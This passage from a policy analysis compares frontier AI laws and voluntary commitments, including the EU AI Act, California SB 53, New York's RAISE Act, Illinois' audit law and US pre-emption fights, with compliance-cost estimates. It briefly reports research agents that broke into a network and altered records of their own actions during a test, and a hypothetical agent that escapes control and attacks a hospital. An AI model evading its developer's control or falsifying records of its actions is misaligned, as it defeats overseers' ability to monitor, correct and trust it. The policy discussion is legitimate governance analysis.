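- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is more useful in one respect than many of the earlier promises. Seven of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI assessed scored zero for internal audit, and very few described an executive in charge of risk. A company that kept to the accord would fill at least part of that gap. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing. The auditors report to the company's board, so the public may never learn what they found.

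Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Sunak had wanted public officials to check the companies' work, but the accord lets the companies choose who checks it. The accord still leaves room for legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

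Pressure for binding rules grew within two weeks. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which The Business Times took as a sign that his opposition to binding requirements was weakening. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, argued in a published letter that voluntary commitments were not enough. CNA reported that they wanted companies to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. LeCun, who blames such incidents on poor engineering, did not sign.

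Companies signed further commitments jointly with governments in Paris in November. On 4 December, King Charles III launched the ten Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. They came out of a meeting he held in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, and people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped draft them. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that facilitated the talks, said their aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

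Most of the principles are very general, stating that AI must serve people and the environment and that prudence at the frontier is common sense. A few are more specific. Humans must remain the ones who decide to kill or convict someone, and red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will require international agreement. The National quotes the text as saying that developers and the organisations that deploy AI should also "share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

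The principles have no enforcement and no reporting requirement, and no company has formally signed them, according to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026). They are a step back from Seoul, where companies at least agreed to set thresholds and publish frameworks that outsiders could examine. The September meeting may have mattered more than the text it produced, because Narayan credited the meeting with helping to restore Britain's access to American models.

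Stuart Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could not go on deciding alone. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reported him as saying that governments were offering tax breaks and data centres to firms that themselves warned of existential risk. At the launch, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chairman, said people needed "the time and space to get the science right", according to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*. His remark sounds more like a reason to slow down the technology, whereas Sunak had used the same lack of understanding in 2023 as a reason to delay the law.

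### Duties that wait for a capability

A government can also write a duty now and have it apply only when a test finds a particular capability. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published for the Bletchley summit, recommended a voluntary version. Companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards were not in place. The Seoul frameworks follow the same pattern. A legislature could make it binding by specifying:

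- the capability, such as taking over a company's computer network without human help
- who designs the test and keeps it up to date
- the result that triggers the duty
- what the developer must then do, such as protecting the model against theft and limiting who can use it

This answers much of Sunak's objection. If the capability never appears, the developer has paid only for the tests. If it does, the government does not have to start drafting a law while companies are selling the model.

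Suppose, for example, that Parliament had passed such a duty in 2023, to apply once a model could complete AISI's simulated network attack in at least 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview would have been the first model to trigger it, in April 2026, and the duty would have applied at once. Without it, any new law would have come after GPT-5.5 matched that result and a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled it. Because Parliament could not have described this test in 2023, it would have had to name the capability in the law and let AISI choose and update the test.

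The threshold would also need a safety margin. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it could grow about 2.4 times between tests if officials tested models every six months.

Biology would be harder because a laboratory trial like the one in 2025 takes weeks and can still end without a clear answer, so few developers would wait for one before releasing each new model. For now, a legislature would probably have to use the written tests, accept some false alarms, and require only cheap safeguards after a first positive result.

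Like any capability threshold, conditional duties miss dangers that nobody has named and give developers a reason not to test. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. Some duties would therefore have to apply from the start. Developers would have to test their models, isolate them during testing, let officials repeat the tests, and report accidents. A government can write these rules without knowing which capability will appear next, and the results would help it decide what to require later.

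Anthropic's change of policy shows why it matters who sets the threshold and the consequence of crossing it. A company that sets both can change them as its models approach the threshold. A legislature can also change them under pressure from industry, but it has to do so in public.

The law must also specify what happens if a model crosses a threshold and no adequate safeguard exists. This could easily happen with loss of control, where most companies' frameworks describe research they hope to do rather than protections they have. Without a safeguard, the developer would have to stop, as the companies at Seoul promised to do. A conditional duty would then be as strict as a licence, and legislators would have to be willing to enforce it against a company that had already spent billions on the model.

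## What do the laws passed since 2023 require?

Since the Bletchley summit, the European Union, South Korea and three American states have passed laws covering the most capable models. None of these laws requires a licence. They mostly make companies' earlier promises legally binding, such as promises to write a safety framework, follow it and report serious accidents, and they penalise companies that don't comply. The laws differ most in what officials can do once a model turns out to be dangerous.

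### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets out four duties for the developer of a model with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could pose in the EU
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate
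- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against attack

The Act does not specify how many tests are enough or how soon "without undue delay" means. The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill in such details. Signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and others have to show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

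The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer decides in advance how much risk it would accept, and promises to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. This is a gate of the kind discussed at Bletchley, except that the developer sets the standard and judges whether the model has met it. The developer sends the AI Office a report on each model when it puts the model on the market, and the office can see the reasoning and dispute it.

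These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring such a request or otherwise breaking the rules.

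### How California replaced SB 1047

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have made developers write safety procedures before training, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The later law left out these requirements, according to the law firm ZwillGen. SB 1047 would also have banned the release of any covered model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a mass-casualty attack or similar harm. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat offence. Given the bill's $100 million cost threshold, the maximum for a first offence would always have been more than $10 million.

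Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and asked a group of experts for the report that Bommasani and colleagues published in 2025.

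Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which draws on that report. SB 53 hardly answers his stated objections. It still covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how customers use them. Its preamble acknowledges that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might need another law. The main change is that SB 53 requires less than the vetoed bill. Newsom's criticism of size as a test was reasonable, but it applies equally to the law he signed. He may have cared more about the burden than the test, or have thought that a crude test matters less when the duties are light.

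The legislature also weakened SB 53 before sending it to the governor. In July 2025 the bill still required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law does not require audits. According to a later Assembly analysis, the legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm.

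### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

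A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it looks for and addresses these risks, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using models internally. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

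The most important provision requires a developer to comply with its own framework. Before 2026, a company that skipped a test it had promised to run risked only criticism. In California it now risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the attorney general can seek in court. Because the law sets no minimum standard for what a framework must achieve, the penalty gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it drops a pledge to pause development, as Anthropic did in February 2026, the law requires it only to explain the decision.

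A $1 million penalty is very small for the largest companies. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also report serious incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but they face no such penalty because the clause applies only to large developers.

The protections for employees are stronger. A developer may not punish staff who work on the risk of serious incidents for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a warning contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it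 would have done the same without the warning. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in might have qualified for protection, depending on their jobs. These provisions do not protect anyone who goes to the press.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Two states have since copied the law's definitions and most of its duties.

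The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original penalties as up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final version has no ban on release and cuts the penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

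The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is still stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, whereas California allows 15 days from discovery. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and large developers pay its costs. The office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, without waiting for the legislature, so New York can respond as models change. The other two states largely lack this ability.

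A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The company names its owners, offices and contacts and pays its share of the costs. This works more like the registration that *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed than like a licence, because nothing in the law allows the office to refuse a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

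Illinois requires an independent audit, which California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, notes that no other state requires such an audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

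Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither an auditor nor the developer it audits may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines the developer's internal controls and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

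This improves on the White House accord of September 2026, which let companies decide what the audit covered and whether to publish it. But the Illinois auditor only has to check whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework is any good, so a developer with weak safeguards could pass if it described them honestly and applied them carefully.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

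The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. No American state has a power this broad, but the fine for ignoring such an order is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government also said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. A large company therefore has little financial reason to obey, though it might still do so to stay on good terms with the government.

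### China

China has no law specifically for frontier models. Its main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which have applied since 15 August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 bans incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, false information and other illegal content. Providers that find illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and tell the authorities.

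Article 17 requires providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, companies get this approval before a public launch, so China's rules come closer to a release licence than any of the Western laws do. An official technical document from 2024 describes the kind of test involved, in which providers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions and must show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable.

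These tests mainly concern what a chatbot tells the public and would reveal little about whether a model could take over a corporate network. Article 2 also exempts companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so the measures would not cover a break-in by agents in an internal test. China's internet regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, which shows that a government can approve models before release on a large scale. But China has not shown that officials can screen models for the dangers discussed at Bletchley, which are much harder to test for.

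### The laws compared

The table leaves out China because its rules mainly deal with content.

| Law | Published framework | Outside audit | Incident reporting | Whistleblower protection | Power to stop a release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Goes to the AI Office; the code asks for a public summary where needed | No annual audit; the code calls for outside evaluators in most cases | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes, through a general EU directive | Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
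| California, SB 53 | Yes | No | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Yes | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes | No | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None in the act | No, once the developer has filed its statement | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | From 2028 | Annual, from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Yes | No, once the developer has filed its statement | $1 million, then $3 million |
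| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No; results go to the ministry | No | A system for handling incidents, with no deadline in the act | None in the act | Minister can order a company to stop a violation | 30 million won |

Legislators have largely put voluntary commitments on a legal footing, the first of the "more ambitious policies" in the Chair's Summary from Bletchley, but have done much less about the others. No Western government presumes a frontier model dangerous until its developer proves it safe. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act came closest with their bans on unreasonably risky releases, but both let the developer judge the risk first, and neither ban survived.

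No law in the table gives officials a routine role in testing models during training or before release. The Commission can evaluate a model, but it decides case by case whether to do so. None of these legislatures has limited how often a model may "fail or surprise". California's SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability, but it did not become law. The EU will require human overseers to be able to stop AI systems in high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, but those rules apply to the system in use rather than to every copy of the underlying model.

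### One incident under two laws

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent in California and the EU. While managing a customer's servers, the agent escapes the developer's control and breaks into a hospital's network. Doctors lose access to medical records, and a patient dies as a result.

In California, a loss of control that causes a death is a "critical safety incident". The developer must report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the agent is still active and more patients are in danger, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The office reviews the report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The report is exempt from California's public records law, so people outside government might see only an anonymous entry in the next annual summary.

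The attorney general can sue if the developer reported late, made a false statement or broke its own framework. If it did none of these things, SB 53 imposes no penalty, no matter how many people died. The family could still sue under ordinary law. No official can use SB 53 to take the agent off the market.

In the EU, the developer has to report the incident to the AI Office and possibly to national authorities. If it has signed the code, it must report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The Commission could then demand the developer's test results, examine the model and have it withdrawn. It could also fine the developer for failing to assess or reduce the risk properly, which is a much wider ground than breaking the developer's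 own framework.

California's and the EU's definitions differ more if a criminal uses the agent to attack the hospital and one person dies. California's might not cover this, because nobody lost control of the model and one death is below the threshold of more than 50 casualties. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes any death that the system causes directly or indirectly.

The gap is even larger for theft. If a foreign government steals a model's parameters, a signatory of the code has five days to report it. In California, New York and Illinois, such theft counts as a critical safety incident only once it results in death or injury. This is probably the worst flaw in the state laws, because by then officials would have lost the chance to warn likely targets.

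California's SB 53 covers accidents inside a company, such as the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, better than the EU's Act does. The EU's Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model that led the attack was a research prototype, so the Act's duties may not have applied. SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, but it is unclear whether it required OpenAI to report the break-in. Because nobody died, the incident would count only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is excluded. The agents did alter records of their own actions during a test of hacking skills, but whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe is arguable. If the incident qualified, OpenAI had to report it by 4 August, 15 days after it found out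 that its agents were responsible.

### Enforcement so far

There has been little time to enforce any of this. The Commission could first use its powers in August 2026, and that month it began with the mildest of them, sending requests for information. A developer that gives wrong or misleading answers can be fined for that alone.

Of the three US state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force by December 2026. California's first public summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints are due from 1 January 2027. They will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers may learn how many incidents companies reported but not which companies had them. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029.

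### Where no such law exists

Britain has no law on frontier models. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and its new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July. By December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill.

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law by then either, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Much of the argument in Washington has been about whether to override state laws, known as pre-emption. Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a law of its own, but it has refused to do so without a replacement for them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the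 Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Trump administration then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill similar to SB 53, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The bill had passed a Utah house committee without dissent, but it died in the senate.

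In March the White House asked Congress to pass a national standard under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to a framework described in *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). States would keep general laws on fraud and consumer protection. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

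None of these measures is a statute, which limits their force. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law, and its executive director, Alan Butler, has opposed each attempt to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The attempts can still work by putting pressure on states, as they apparently did in Utah. Colorado also replaced its AI Act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

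### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious federal proposal comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI. In exchange, large developers would have had to pass through a licensed auditor's review every six months and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A month-long violation could therefore have cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. One of them, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, later said that three years is a very long time in AI.

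On 23 July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill taken from that draft, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would set national rules on transparency, independent audits and incident reports, with greater duties for larger developers. It would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in those areas, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

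The technology industry wants a single standard, arguing that companies cannot easily follow dozens of different laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says that companies need a harmonised national approach and that pre-emption "for its own sake" is not the aim. His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone. The concern is fair for AI in general but much weaker for frontier safety, where only three states have laws and all three use what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours would meet the deadline in all three. Each law would also allow developers to meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if one ever exists.

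Trahan has since changed her position on pre-emption. On 19 November she published an outline under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models with little human involvement.

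A federal floor would keep Illinois' audits and New York's disclosure statements if the federal law had nothing as strong. But someone would have to decide which law is more protective, which could be difficult if, for example, a state gave companies less time to report incidents but defined incidents more narrowly than the federal law does. Butler would prefer Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts.

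The Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections, which makes a floor more likely than a freeze. But with at least 259 of 435 House seats, they would still be short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by Trump. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

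## What does oversight cost in innovation, and who pays?

The dispute over pre-emption is partly about the harm regulation can do to innovation. Regulation can make companies spend money on compliance, delay their products, and keep some projects from starting. It may also make it harder for small companies to compete with large ones. Developers pay for compliance directly, while the other effects fall partly on customers and would-be competitors and are much harder to measure.

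Most of the laws are too new for direct evidence of their costs. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) says there are "no reliable calculations" of what the AI Act costs businesses. The available figures are forecasts, many of them from people with a stake in the answer.

### Spending on compliance

Two estimates of the burden of complying with frontier AI rules come from opposite sides of the debate. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) aimed to persuade negotiators to adopt stricter rules. It covers the European Parliament's draft rather than the final Act, and that draft was tougher than the other versions under discussion. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, opposed New York's RAISE Act. For *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he asked leading chatbots to read the bill as it stood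 before later amendments and estimate how many hours of work compliance would take.

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart also compared the cost of a proposed federal reporting rule for frontier developers with that of California's broader privacy rules. The table puts these figures next to the EU's estimate for high-risk uses of AI.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Estimated cost | Method |
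|---|---|---|---|
| EU Parliament's draft on general-purpose models | Model developers | €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model, depending on its size | The Future Society added up salaries, evaluators' fees and paperwork |
| New York, RAISE Act as of June 2025 | Frontier developers | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Rinehart asked chatbots |
| Proposed US reporting rule | Up to 15 companies | 5,000 hours a year in total | Commerce Department estimate |
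| California, privacy risk assessments | About 13,000 to 52,000 businesses | $207 million in the first year in total | Economists hired by the state assumed 120 hours per business |
| EU, high-risk uses of AI | Providers of those systems | €100 million to €500 million a year in total, plus about €100 million for verification | Commission's 2021 impact assessment |

None of these methods is strong. When Rinehart asked three chatbots about the federal rule, they estimated 280, 380 and 1,140 hours per company. He calls his own estimates "heroic". Industry groups told the Commerce Department that 5,000 hours was far too low.

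Still, the two sides roughly agree on the amount of work. The largest item in The Future Society's estimate is a team of five working on evaluations for at least three months, or roughly 2,500 hours. Rinehart's highest figure is 2,810 hours, which would cost about $283,000 at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers.

For a model the size of GPT-4, The Future Society's estimate works out as follows:

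€507,500 (internal evaluations) + €160,939 (outside evaluations) + €360,000 (documentation and quality management) ≈ €1.03 million

€1.03 million ÷ €457 million (investment in the model) ≈ 0.22%

This percentage is too low because the €457 million includes the full price of 25,000 chips that the developer can use again. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) instead counts only the final training run's share of the hardware cost. At Heim and Koessler's rental prices, the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million, and compliance for a model of that size would cost about 15% of that. Adding The Future Society's €41 million for a year of salaries to the chip rental lowers the share to about 2%.

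The estimate also includes no extra cost for protecting a model from theft, because The Future Society assumed that companies already did much of what the draft required. The final Act requires that protection, and it was the area where companies did worst in Wang and colleagues' study of voluntary commitments. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts training programmes for 2026's frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If the true compliance cost for the largest models were ten times the estimate, or about $15 million, it would add 5% to a $300 million programme. That increase would be noticeable but unlikely to stop the project.

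Rules that cover AI in general can be a much heavier burden for an individual company. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) cites an EU estimate of €29,277 a year for a product that cost €170,000 to develop, or 17% of that cost, and describes even this estimate as too low. The Commission's staff paper gives a lower estimate of around €10,000 for companies that already follow standard procedures, plus up to €7,500 for verification.

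General rules also cost more in total. At the same lawyer's wage, the 5,000 hours for the federal frontier rule would cost about $0.5 million, roughly 1/400 of the first-year cost of California's risk assessments. Limiting duties to frontier developers therefore greatly reduces compliance spending and leaves it with companies that can better afford it, as Buhl and colleagues note.

### Later releases

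The American and European laws don't make a company wait for permission to release a model. Any delay comes from the tests, some of which the developer can run during training. A licence would cause longer delays. The Future Society assumed that an outside evaluation of a 10^26 FLOP model would take three months and that 90% of such models would need a second one. On those assumptions, if a regulator made every model pass before release, the average wait would be 5.7 months (1.9 × 3).

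The Future Society counted the evaluators' fees but not the sales lost during those months. If rivals may overtake a model within the year, the lost sales could easily exceed everything the company spends on compliance. OpenAI executives evidently considered that time valuable in 2026, when they put the release schedule ahead of their employees' warnings.

Limiting the rules to frontier developers should cause fewer delays. Buhl and colleagues expect reviews to be quicker and more thorough when there are few developers to review. Under the EU's rules for high-risk uses, by contrast, many companies may need the same assessment bodies, and the European Commission warned that a shortage of these bodies could keep products off the market. However, a delay to a frontier model affects more people, because it also delays every product that other companies planned to build on it.

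### Projects that nobody starts

No study has measured how many AI projects frontier rules have prevented, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of regulation. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied French companies with close to 50 employees. Before 2018, a company that reached 50 had to set up a works council, spend a minimum share of its revenue on training and meet several other duties, according to the same economists' *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* (2021). The data covered more than 150,000 companies from 1994 to 2007, as reported by ITIF (2021), an American technology think tank.

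If the duties discourage growth, companies just below the threshold should be the most reluctant to innovate, because a successful product might push them over it. Aghion and colleagues found that the share of companies that innovated did fall sharply just below 50 employees. When demand for their products rose, these companies also increased their innovation much less than others did.

The economists then fitted a model of the whole economy to these results and estimated that the regulation reduced innovation by about 5.4% and welfare by the equivalent of 2.2% of consumption. About four-fifths of the loss came from companies innovating less, and the rest from fewer new companies and a shift towards smaller ones. The regulation reduced only incremental innovation, and companies that innovated despite the rules tended to aim for bigger breakthroughs.

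AI developers would probably react to a sharp threshold too. California's fuller duties start at $500 million in revenue, which gives a developer just below that a reason to stay there, but a weak one, since even $1.5 million in compliance costs would be only 0.3% of its revenue. The 5.4% figure doesn't carry over to frontier AI, because it comes from labour rules that affected companies throughout the French economy, while few companies anywhere train frontier models. It is a better warning about general AI rules that become stricter as a company grows. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed extending some of the relief for small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones, which would move this threshold but not remove it.

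Research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is closer to AI in subject. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture investment in EU start-ups with that in the United States and the rest of the world, before and after the law took effect in May 2018. EU start-ups made fewer deals and raised less money than the others, especially if they were new, relied on data or sold to consumers. The data ended less than a year after the law took effect, according to INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

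The size of the effect is less certain. The PR Newswire press release *GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth* gives 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal, which together would cut total investment by about half. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* reports a 36% fall, citing the published version.

In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) used data from 2014 to 2019 and found that American investors pulled back from the EU, but partly made up for the fall by investing more often alongside European lead investors.

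The GDPR applies to almost any company that handles personal data, including very small start-ups. The findings are therefore a reasonable guide to the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, which can also apply to small companies, but a poor guide to its rules on frontier models. The fall in investment may also overstate the loss to society, because some of the missing start-ups may have depended on practices the law was meant to stop. Investment fell much less when the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 than when it took effect two years later, so the full effect of the AI Act may not appear until companies have to comply.

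### Do large companies want rules to hold back their rivals?

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that large AI companies were promoting fear of the technology to bring in rules that would burden their competitors. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry it is supposed to control. The large companies would also have to pay for compliance, but they could afford costs that their smaller rivals could not.

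A law that applied equally to smaller and larger models would favour the bigger company. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, put the cost of documentation and quality management at €360,000 whatever the size of the model. Partly because that cost is fixed, compliance takes 1.34% of the investment in a 10^24 FLOP model but 0.07% for a 10^26 FLOP model, by its figures.

The American laws avoid most of this problem through their compute and revenue thresholds. New York's definition of a frontier developer, set out in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), excludes a start-up that only builds an application on someone else's model. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that training a frontier model already cost around $100 million, more than most companies could pay. A million dollars in compliance costs makes little difference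 to a company that can't afford to train such a model. The companies most exposed are challengers that have just crossed a threshold, and more companies will cross one as computing gets cheaper.

The companies' requests are mixed evidence for the capture argument. OpenAI's and Microsoft's calls for licences in 2023 fit it well, because a newcomer would find a licence hardest to get. But the companies did not divide by size over the EU's code of practice. Mistral, a much smaller French developer, accepted it, while Meta refused and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as reported in *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. A group quoted in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) complained that the EU had not raised its "outdated compute threshold". Raising it would free smaller developers first, and a company trying to burden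 its rivals would want the opposite.

The industry has also pressed for a single federal standard to replace state laws. This suggests a different kind of capture, in which companies welcome regulation in principle and then work to keep it mild. California and New York both dropped their strictest provisions before their laws were final, though that alone doesn't show who was responsible.

The 2026 calls for binding rules are harder to explain as an attack on rivals, because the rules that Amodei and OpenAI's Lehane asked for would apply first to the companies with the most advanced models, including their own. By the time Lehane wrote, OpenAI also had the Hugging Face break-in to worry about. The leading companies could still benefit, because they already have large safety teams and each rival would have to pass the same checks as it caught up.

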